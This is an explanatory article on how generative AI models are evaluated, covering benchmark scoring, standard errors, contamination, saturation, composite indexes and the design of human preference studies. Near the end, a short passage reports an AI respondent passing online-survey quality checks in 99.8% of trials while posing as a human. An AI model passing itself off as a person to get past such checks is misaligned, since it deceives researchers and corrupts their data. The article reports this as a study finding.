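# Evaluating subjective qualities of generative model outputs alongside benchmark performance

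## What a benchmark can score and what depends on the judge

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, code, images or speech in response to a request, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models, which generate text one piece at a time. Developers and outside researchers evaluate generative models in two broad ways. They run objective benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose answers can be scored against a key, a test or some other rule that does not depend on the judge's taste. They also collect judgements, from people or other models, about subjective qualities such as tone or style, on which competent judges can differ without either being mistaken. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, while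 13.0% used any human ratings.

Suppose a user writes: "A jacket costs £80 after a 20% discount. What was the full price? Explain in under 60 words, for someone who hates maths." One model replies that if p is the pre-discount price, then (1 − 0.20)p = 80, so p = 80/0.80 = £100. Another replies that discounts confuse everybody, but you just put the 20% back on, and since 20% of £80 is £16, the jacket must have cost £96. The terse reply is correct, but the friendly one is wrong because the shop took 20% off the full price, not off £80. A 20% discount on £96 leaves £76.80.

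Some questions about these replies have the same answer for every reader. The full price was £100, and a short script can count the words. Whether the friendly reply is warm or patronising depends on the reader, as does whether the algebra counts as an explanation. "Which reply is better?" combines both kinds of question, and people will weigh them differently.

Research has found both correct answers that are hard to check and wrong answers that people like. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and Chen, 2024) found that training a model only to reach correct answers on school maths problems can make its solutions less clear and harder to check. Training for checkable solutions instead reduces accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding this loss by having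 one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), participants compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation. In interviews, they mentioned the polite language and textbook style. The error rate is out of date because models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the participants' difficulty in noticing the errors depends less on the model.

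### From an answer key to one person's taste

Many questions fall between fact and taste. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, put the year Netflix was founded at the objective end of a range and the choice of a baby's name at the subjective end. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, divide the range into three for data labellers: content that anyone can observe, such as a word count; patterns that guidelines can define but that leave room for reasonable disagreement; and judgements that draw on labellers' own backgrounds and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist.

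Properties of model outputs can be divided into four categories: those that can be checked against an answer key or test, those settled by expert agreement, those that depend on a population's preferences, and those that depend on one person's taste. The last two are separate because a company can know what its users prefer on average without knowing what a particular user likes. Most properties that evaluators care about belong to more than one category.

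| Property | Where it sits | What would settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Key or test | The known answer or a reliable record |
| Code correctness | Key or test, with expert agreement for what tests miss | Running the program; review by experienced engineers |
| Instruction following | Key or test for "under 60 words"; a population's preferences for "keep it light" | A script; a sample of readers |
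| Clarity | Mostly a population's preferences, partly testable | Whether the intended readers understand |
| Helpfulness | All four steps | Depends on the request |
| Tone | A population's preferences and one person's taste | A survey for the average; nothing for the individual |
| Literary style | Expert agreement in part, then taste | Trained readers, where they agree |

Clarity is easier to test than it seems. Kirchner and Chen gave people a limited time to judge whether solutions were correct, and the judges became more accurate as training made honest solutions more legible. But anyone running such a test has to choose the audience first, because the algebra about the jacket is clear to an engineer and may not be to other readers.

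Tests can't measure everything that experts look for in code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, and it grades each proposed fix by running automated tests. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of such projects to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who or what had written each one. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that these maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. Some rejections concerned bugs that the tests had missed, which is still a matter of correctness. Others concerned verbose code or a project's conventions, which can be judged only by the maintainers' shared standards.

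A question can remain subjective even when experts answer it. In an example from Blumer and colleagues, an expert can assess how novel a business plan is and how much capital it needs, but someone still has to decide how much capital that novelty is worth. Expert agreement counts as a step on the scale only for questions on which experts do agree.

Judges agree somewhat about literary style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed pairs of short literary excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, to 28 readers from graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general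 readers. The trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers leaned towards the AI ones. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar split across five collections of stories, with 101 readers in all. A mostly lay group gave more weight to readability and richness of vocabulary, and a mostly expert group gave more weight to how themes develop and feelings shift through a story.

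When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, both groups came to prefer the AI excerpts, and kappa among the trained readers rose to 0.67 for writing quality. Kappa therefore depends on the texts being compared as well as the property being judged.

Judgments of tone and layout depend most on the individual rater. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), an analysis of 200 cases in which raters disagreed, lists response style as one cause, with raters choosing more by their own tastes than by the content. It also lists prompts so vague that each answer addresses a different valid reading. A clearer prompt would remove much of this second kind of disagreement, though it may look like a difference in taste.

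### Why helpfulness is mixed

A wrong answer rarely helps anyone. The friendly reply about the jacket is no use to a customer who needs the full price for an insurance claim, even if it puts the customer at ease. Ratings support this. Raters for *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, were told to score every answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness (1 would be a perfect match), 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity.

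The correctness score in *HelpSteer2* already includes some instruction following, because the guidelines define a correct answer as one that also covers everything the instruction required. Almost all the answers were coherent, so coherence varied too little to predict much about helpfulness. For both reasons, we shouldn't conclude that helpfulness is 94% correctness.

Raters also may not keep the scales apart. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these answers down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, even though being off topic does not make an answer less factual and they had been instructed to judge facts in absolute terms. A bad overall impression of an answer probably affects its score on every scale, which would push the correlation up.

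Correctness can't distinguish between two correct answers, so any remaining difference in helpfulness depends on the judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Even if each rater is entirely consistent, their average score combines three different measurements.

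### Subjective properties and noisy measurements

Subjectivity is different from unreliability, though people often confuse them. A property is subjective if competent judges could disagree about it without any of them being wrong, whereas a measurement is unreliable if repeating it would give a different result.

An objective property can still be measured badly. Whether a program works is about as objective as anything on the scale, but benchmark tests can get it wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed, which made up a little over a quarter of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests, including tests that reject working code. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates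 that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests enforce details that the prompt never mentioned, and others accept incomplete fixes. Human checks of facts can be unreliable too. When Hosking and colleagues asked raters to mark several kinds of error, the raters agreed least about factual errors, which have a right answer but take effort to look up.

The general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues barely agreed with one another (kappa of 0.08), but the study still measured their average preference quite precisely. Their odds of choosing the AI excerpt for writing quality were 1.82 times those of choosing the human one (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.15). An average over hundreds of readers can be stable even when their tastes vary widely. A publisher can learn something about the market from that average, but very little about what any one reader will prefer.

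Researchers can also produce high agreement by choosing which data to keep. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 across more than 40,000 comparisons of two answers. For each comparison, they collected three to five judgements and kept the three that agreed most. They then dropped any comparison on which even those three were far apart, partly because the task might be too subjective. This filtering is sensible for building a clean training set, but it makes the 0.89 nearly useless as evidence of how much people agree on the quality of answers.

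Some measurements of subjective qualities are noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. In about a fifth of the 683 pairs they examined from one dataset, the two scores differed by 15 points or more. One rater gave a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that this rater had no preference to measure and gave a number because the form required one.

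Kraus and Kroll conclude that evaluators should reduce disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, but should not average away disagreement that comes from different tastes or beliefs, because it is itself a finding. The maintainers in METR's study showed some of both kinds. When researchers showed them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%, partly because the issues were old and the usual automated checks were missing. But they also judged about 85% of the same fixes to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

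### Construct validity

A measurement can be repeatable and still fail to measure what it was meant to. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by violence and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

That study lacked construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that AI evaluation should borrow its methods from the social sciences, where researchers have measured contested concepts such as ideology and democracy for decades. Their framework has four levels. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word. The *systematized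 concept* is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer could see. *Measurement instruments* are the tools, such as test questions, rating guidelines and scoring rules. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

The background concept of friendliness in a reply, for example, includes warmth, informality, patience and flattery. An evaluator might systematize it as the absence of condescension plus some acknowledgement of the user's situation, then write guidelines for raters, then collect scores. Separating these steps helps distinguish two kinds of dispute that are often confused. A user's objection that acknowledgement feels fake is about the definition, while a statistician's objection that the raters were all in their twenties is about the instrument. Users without technical training can help argue about the definition if somebody has written it down, but Wallach and colleagues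 complain that machine-learning researchers often test for a concept without first defining it.

Objective benchmarks need the same scrutiny. An answer to a maths problem is right or wrong, but "mathematical reasoning" is contested, and Wallach and colleagues note that maths benchmarks define it differently. They describe checking whether a test covers the important parts of the concept, whether its scores agree with other tests of the same thing and differ from tests of other things, and whether they predict anything outside the test. Models' scores on some maths benchmarks rose and fell with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data, so those benchmarks failed the check that scores differ from tests of other things. Bean and colleagues add that exams set for students without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model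 can handle larger numbers. In their review, 53.4% of articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and 47.8% of the definitions that articles gave for what they were measuring were contested.

Wallach and colleagues respond to the objection that existing evaluations "kind of work" and everyone already uses them by arguing that this is no longer good enough now that companies deploy these systems so widely. They support their framework with worked examples but do not show that benchmarks built with it predict real-world performance better than existing ones. The framework may still be the easiest improvement available, since writing down a definition takes little effort.

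### How a model is made

Both kinds of measurement also serve as training signals. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in very large collections of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but is not yet a dependable assistant. All training after that is called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes the base model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal rates them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely.

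The reward can come from an automatic check, such as a known answer or a set of tests for a program. This is called a verifiable reward, and it suits more objective qualities. For qualities that can't be checked this way, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would choose, based on comparisons people have made. Its score then stands in for a human judge's on far more responses than people could read. Preference tuning means training a model towards answers that people prefer, or that a stand-in for them rates highly. Developers combine these stages in various orders.

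A reward model learns to judge text from the comparisons it is trained on, and these may mostly teach it to spot errors. For *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a team at ByteDance Seed and M-A-P built 1,800 pairs of creative texts, screening out factual and grammatical errors and large differences in length so that preferences would depend on creative quality. Four standard reward models, which output a single score, agreed with trained annotators on an average of 52.7% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Leading reward models exceed 95% on RewardBench, an older benchmark that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions.

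The contrast somewhat overstates the gap. Wang and colleagues point out that RewardBench contains cues that reveal the preferred answer, such as a box around the final result in preferred maths answers but not in rejected ones. The labels on the creative pairs are also less certain, because only two of three annotators had to agree on the better text. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before it scores can still predict most creative preferences, matching the annotators on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones.

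## How an objective benchmark produces a score

To score a model on an objective benchmark, evaluators put each question into a prompt, find the answer in the model's reply, mark it by a fixed rule and average the marks. People decide how each of these steps works, and different decisions can give the same model very different scores.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, is a typical case. The benchmark file holds each question, its four options and the correct answer. A prompt template, or fixed wording with gaps to fill, combines the question and options with instructions for answering. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA to test ten language models, each trained by a different AI agent from the same base model. Its template required a final line of the form "Answer: X". The model could reason before that line, within a length limit for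 the whole reply. A program then found the line and compared its letter with the key. A match scored 1 and anything else scored 0. Each question appeared eight times with its options in different orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would not help, which made 1,584 answers per model.

Multiple choice is easy to mark, but a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. Exact match makes lucky guesses less likely because the model must produce the answer itself. It suits AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. It works less well when a correct answer can take several forms, since a script that compares characters will mark 0.5 wrong if the key is 1/2. HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question revision of a difficult academic test called Humanity's Last Exam, has many such answers. The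 testing company Artificial Analysis therefore uses a language model to decide whether the reply and the key are equivalent, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Two correct programs can look very different, so evaluators usually run code instead of comparing it with an answer key. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, in areas such as system administration and data processing, which a model attempts by typing commands. Each task has its own tests, and the model passes a task only if every test passes.

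Artificial Analysis attempts each Terminal-Bench task three times and reports pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. A model that succeeds on two of its three attempts at a task scores two-thirds of a point. Other scoring rules can give very different results. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The higher figure is relevant to someone who can easily check four attempts and keep one that works, but anyone who can't check them needs the first attempt to be right.

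### When the program cannot find the answer

In the study by Huang and colleagues, a model trained by an agent running StepFun's Step 5 Preview left out the required final line in 1,504 of its 1,584 GPQA answers. It scored 2.3%, when random guessing in the right format would have scored about 25%. All of its roughly 36 marks came from the 80 answers that included the line, so it was right about 45% of the time when the scoring program could read its answer. Those 80 answers may not be typical, so 45% is not a safe estimate of how much science the model knows, but it is a far better estimate than 2.3%.

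A more forgiving program would not always help. The model trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 left out the line 1,335 times and scored 10.3%, but in many of these cases it had not finished reasoning, so there may have been no answer to find.

Huang and colleagues reported the official scores anyway. This is defensible because the instruction was clear and any software that relied on the final line would have failed too. But the score then measures instruction following as well as science, and most readers will assume it measures only science. Artificial Analysis aims to accept valid variations in how a model presents its answer. Under either policy, evaluators could avoid most of the confusion by publishing the number of unreadable answers next to the score.

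### The standard error

A score is also an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have asked. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For questions with right-or-wrong answers,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

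where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions.

Suppose a model scores 80% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 74% to 86%. AIME has only 30 problems, so a model that solves 20 of them (66.7%) has a standard error of √(0.667 × 0.333/30) = 0.086, or 8.6 points, and an interval from about 50% to 84%. A test this small can distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but it can't reliably distinguish a model that solves 20 problems from one that solves 22.

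Asking each question several times reduces only part of this error. Models usually generate text partly at random, so they may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Repetition averages out that randomness, but not the error that comes from which questions happened to be in the test. Miller works through a case in which questions range evenly from those the model never solves to those it always solves. Two attempts per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. On a 30-question test of this kind, the standard error would be 9.1 points with one attempt per question, and more attempts could not bring it below 5.3. Adding more questions reduces both parts of the error.

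Evaluators also have to avoid counting repeated attempts as new questions. If we put all 1,584 GPQA answers into the formula, the standard error at 80% drops to 1.0 point, but the eight orderings of each question are not independent. The correct figure lies between 1.0 and 2.8 points, depending on how often the model's answer changes with the order. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. This correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, a set of 250 maths questions each asked in ten languages, and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage.

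Miller advises against turning off the model's randomness, although doing so would take less computation. On a true-or-false question, a model that is right 60% of the time would then be right every time, and one that is right 40% of the time would be wrong every time. The score would be the same on every run, but it would depend more on which questions were chosen.

Most readers want to compare models, and the difference between two scores has its own standard error. For two models near 80% on GPQA, it is about 4.0 points if we treat the scores as independent. But both models answered the same questions and probably missed many of the same ones. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question lowers the standard error to 2.8 points. A gap of about 5.6 points, instead of 7.9, would then be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and smaller gaps may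 be noise. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, notes that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

A standard error does not account for a mistake that affects every run. For example, asking each GPQA question eight times did not correct the score of the model that left out its final line.

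### Choosing settings, tasks and weights

In the study by Huang and colleagues, the Muse-trained model scored 66.7% on AIME, while NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, scored 21.7%. The gap is too large to be chance, but it is a poor guide to which model is better at mathematics, because the Muse-trained model had learned to reason at length and the NVIDIA model ran with its reasoning mode turned off. Huang and colleagues chose that setting because it was closest to how most of the agents' models answered, which was reasonable for the study as a whole.

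The software around a model can also affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar turn-based environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work.

A composite index also requires a decision about how much each test should count. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, for a total of 26.0. If knowledge work counted for half and the other categories shared the rest equally, the total would be 30.9. A company buying a model for office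 work might well prefer that weighting. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* reweights tests by profession. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, counts for 15% of the main index and 30% of the finance one.

Some weights reflect a view of what good performance is. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the share of questions a model gets right counts for 10% of the main index, and how well it avoids guessing when it doesn't know counts for 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, came second for accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It therefore earned only about two of the five index points available for not guessing. Giving those points more weight would make sense for medical or legal questions.

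The conversion to a common scale also affects the result. AA-Briefcase produces a rating instead of a percentage, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. A model that improves by 100 rating points gains 0.75 points on the index, but would gain 1.5 if the divisor were 1,000.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model's training data included test items. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem, and its score will overstate how well it handles new problems. Contamination can happen by accident, because public test questions get copied into other datasets.

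The AI agents that Huang and colleagues studied used mostly public data for training, and two of them checked it for benchmark items without being specifically told to. GPT-6 Astra found items from MMLU-Pro and IFEval on the first day and from MATH-500 and HumanEval on the second, and both times it restarted training from the base model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro removed 92,477 rows of data on the first day and 113,686 on the second. These checks are good evidence that contamination is common in public training data, but they don't show how much it would have raised the scores.

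New questions reduce the risk that a model has seen them in training. AIME has new problems every year, and the Muse-trained model's data contained only one problem from the 2026 competition, a problem that had been public before the exam. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, so a model may have read about those vulnerabilities in training. OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a version limited to vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, the two models scored 39.0% and 11.5%, according to noze. Familiarity with the older vulnerabilities could explain the drop, but the newer ones may also be harder. Astra led by a wide margin on both versions, so the comparison between the models is more trustworthy than either model's score.

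Evaluators can also keep questions secret. Artificial Analysis uses a private part of AutomationBench, a test of work in business software, and it removed 600 published questions from AA-Omniscience. However, outsiders can't check private questions for errors like those OpenAI found in public coding benchmarks. Secrecy also depends on who has access. The software company Vellum points out that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This puts OpenAI in a different position from its competitors, though it doesn't show that the company trained on the questions.

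### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Vellum lists 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so in one generation the test went from very hard for OpenAI's models to nearly useless for ranking them. GPT-6 Astra also scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, which means it got about eight questions wrong. At that level, one error in the answer key can matter as much as a real difference between two models.

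When leading models answer most of a test correctly, benchmark makers remove the easy questions or replace the whole test. In early 2026, version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index dropped three widely used tests that leading models had largely mastered and added harder ones. The current version includes CritPt v2, a set of 70 physics problems, but Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of them. It dropped the other 30 because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the remaining 40 would score 71% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset. Scores from different versions of a test therefore can't be plotted on one graph to show progress.

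### What developers report now

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as a new standard for professional work, and the benchmarks reflect that emphasis. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists results on Agents' Last Exam (multistep professional work), Terminal-Bench-Science, the Vals Science Index, FrontierCode, LifeVal and Harvey LAB-AA (legal assignments). Many of the results are reported alongside price, such as a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the price. Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used, so the two models may not have been scored on quite the same tasks.

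Astra's 9-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science is less certain than it looks. The test has 70 tasks, so 9 points is about six tasks. With one attempt per task and no task-by-task comparison of the two models, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 8 points. Repeating the attempts and comparing the models task by task would reduce it. The announcement's headline figure has no margin of error.

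On Harvey LAB-AA, a small improvement in the work can produce a large increase in the score. Artificial Analysis has three model judges assess each piece of legal work against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and a judge passes the work only if it meets every criterion. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will pass 36% of tasks. At 98% per criterion, it will pass 67%. OpenAI's claim that Astra more than doubled Fable's pass rate could reflect a fairly small improvement in the work itself, although a lawyer who needs every detail to be right may still care about the doubling.

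Model judges are also common in the Intelligence Index, as the marking methods published by Artificial Analysis show.

| Evaluation | Weight | How answers are marked |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Model judges use a rubric and compare pairs of submissions |
| FrontierCode | 15% | Tests, plus a model judge with a rubric |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | A model judge compares the answer with a key |
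| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Tests |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | A model judge compares the answer with a key |
| Terminal-Bench | 10% | Tests |
| CritPt (hard subset) | 10% | An automatic grading server |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 5% | A model judge with a rubric |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Scripts check the final state of the software |

Five of the nine evaluations, with 60% of the index's weight, use a model as a grader, but less than 60% of the index depends on taste. AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond make up 25% of the index, and their graders only have to recognise a known answer in different words. The other 35% requires more judgement, though many rubric criteria are factual. AA-Briefcase requires the most, because its judges also decide which of two submissions has the deeper analysis and which looks more professional.

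## How to run a human preference study

Evaluators ask people to judge qualities such as tone because there is no answer key for them. In a human preference study, judges usually make pairwise comparisons, in which they read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The results depend on who the judges are, what they read and how researchers word the question.

### Judges and prompts

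Volunteers are the cheapest judges. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known public website for comparing models, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site has collected well over a million votes, but from people interested enough in AI to compare chatbots without pay.

Researchers who want more control recruit and pay their judges. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) hired 428 people through Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online studies, to compare interfaces that models had generated in reply to users' questions. All were native English speakers in the United States who had a degree and a job, regularly used chatbots and had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks. Such requirements favour careful judges but exclude most of the public. Other studies, such as HUMAINE, recruit across demographic groups.

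Some questions require expert raters. *PATS* (2026), a study of AI tutors, recruited 120 teachers and asked them which of two tutoring conversations gave the better learning experience. Teachers probably know more about this than students do, but the study measured teachers' opinions, not how much anyone learned.

The prompts can come from the researchers or from the judges. A fixed set gives every model the same tasks, but people who wrote a prompt know what they wanted from it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used stored details about the person and the other did not. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the plain one 41.9%. Automatic evaluators chose personalised answers substantially more often than the participants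 did, even with access to the same details. The percentages don't describe everyday use, because researchers had picked the questions where the stored details changed the answer most.

Judges can also answer on someone else's behalf. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people read a description of an imaginary user and decided which coding answer would serve that user better. This way everyone judges for the same audience, but their votes are guesses about what that user would prefer.

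### Comparisons inside a product

In most studies, judges compare two answers to a single prompt. Whole conversations reveal more, such as whether a model stops following an earlier instruction, but two conversations soon diverge, so judges are no longer comparing answers to the same prompt.

SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard from the data-labelling company Scale AI, avoids this by comparing one reply at a time within an ongoing chat. Scale AI gives its contributors free access to leading models through an app called Playground, which they use for their own work. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (Scale AI, 2025), the app occasionally prompts a user to compare two replies, and the user can decline before seeing either. One reply comes from the model already in use and the other from a challenger. Both appear at the same time with the models' names hidden, and the user chooses left,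 right, "both good" or "both bad". The app then reveals the names and continues the chat from the winning reply.

People in Playground use some models far more than others. If Scale picked challengers in the same proportions, rarely used models would get too few votes to rank, so it gives priority to pairs with few votes or uncertain results.

This design collects opinions about real requests from people who had a reason to make them. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that voting is unpaid, which removes one incentive to click through quickly. Users with fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the total, so no small group dominates. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes in a large sample from 2023 and 2024.

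The voters still aren't a cross-section of the public. Their median age is 31, and Scale puts 88.6% of them in its college-educated categories, which include current students. Their prompts are mostly conversational, with coding at 12.4% and reasoning at 4.0%. Versions of Claude that reasoned at length before replying beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to give them an overall advantage. The overall ranking may therefore be a poor guide for a company whose staff ask hard technical questions.

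The earlier conversation may also bias the vote toward the current model. That model wrote the previous replies, so its next one may fit better or feel familiar. Scale includes a term for this bias in its rating calculation.

### Blinding, questions and ties

Judges who know which company made an answer may vote for the company rather than the answer. If one model always appears on the left, a habit of choosing the left will look like a preference for that model. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, randomised which side each answer appeared on and kept the same advertiser from appearing in consecutive questions. Hiding the models' names rarely blinds judges completely, since a regular user may recognise a model's catchphrases or speed.

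Researchers also have to choose what to ask the judges. If they ask "Which is better?" about the two jacket replies, each judge decides how much a wrong price matters. They can focus the comparison on style by asking "Which would you rather receive, assuming both are correct?", though judges may struggle to ignore an error they have noticed.

A rating scale can show that both answers are poor, which a pairwise choice can't, but one judge's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4. Researchers can collect both kinds of judgment. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 ratings and pairwise preferences on open-ended answers, with 25 people rating each answer, to measure the spread of opinions as well as the average.

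Separate questions about qualities such as clarity and tone can help explain an overall preference, but they may also change it by telling judges what to look for, so researchers can ask for the overall verdict first. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar the answers in each pair were overall. They did not receive the instructions for separate ratings of meaning and form until the next day.

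The study also needs a rule for ties. *HREF* (2024) allowed them only when two answers were indistinguishable in quality, while *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) required a choice every time. Forced choices produce more usable votes, but some of them will be guesses. According to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), ties make up 30–40% of arena comparisons and are about 1.35 times as likely on highly objective questions. If two models both name the right capital city, for example, raters may have no reason to prefer either answer. A tie can therefore result from an easy prompt rather than from equally capable models.

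A single tie button also records two excellent answers and two useless ones as the same result. Showdown has separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons, but its rating calculation counts either one as half a win for each model.

### Attention checks and exclusions

Inattentive judges add noise, and researchers can catch some of them with questions that have a known answer. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three posts in each set of 30 that told participants which label to select, and excluded anyone who failed two. *HREF* screened people in advance. It tested 50 candidates on ten pairs of answers in which one was clearly better, required at least nine correct choices, and recruited 16 people.

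Excluding people for disagreeing is riskier. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) dropped one of its six judges, who agreed with the other five less (0.49) than they agreed among themselves (0.56). That judge may have been careless or may have had different tastes, and removing the least typical judge will nearly always make the rest look more consistent. Researchers can limit the problem by fixing their exclusion rules before they see the votes and reporting the results with and without the excluded people.

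Online studies also need to check that the judges are people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed standard quality checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. Such respondents may still be uncommon. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded that study and supplied its detector, which outsiders can't test.

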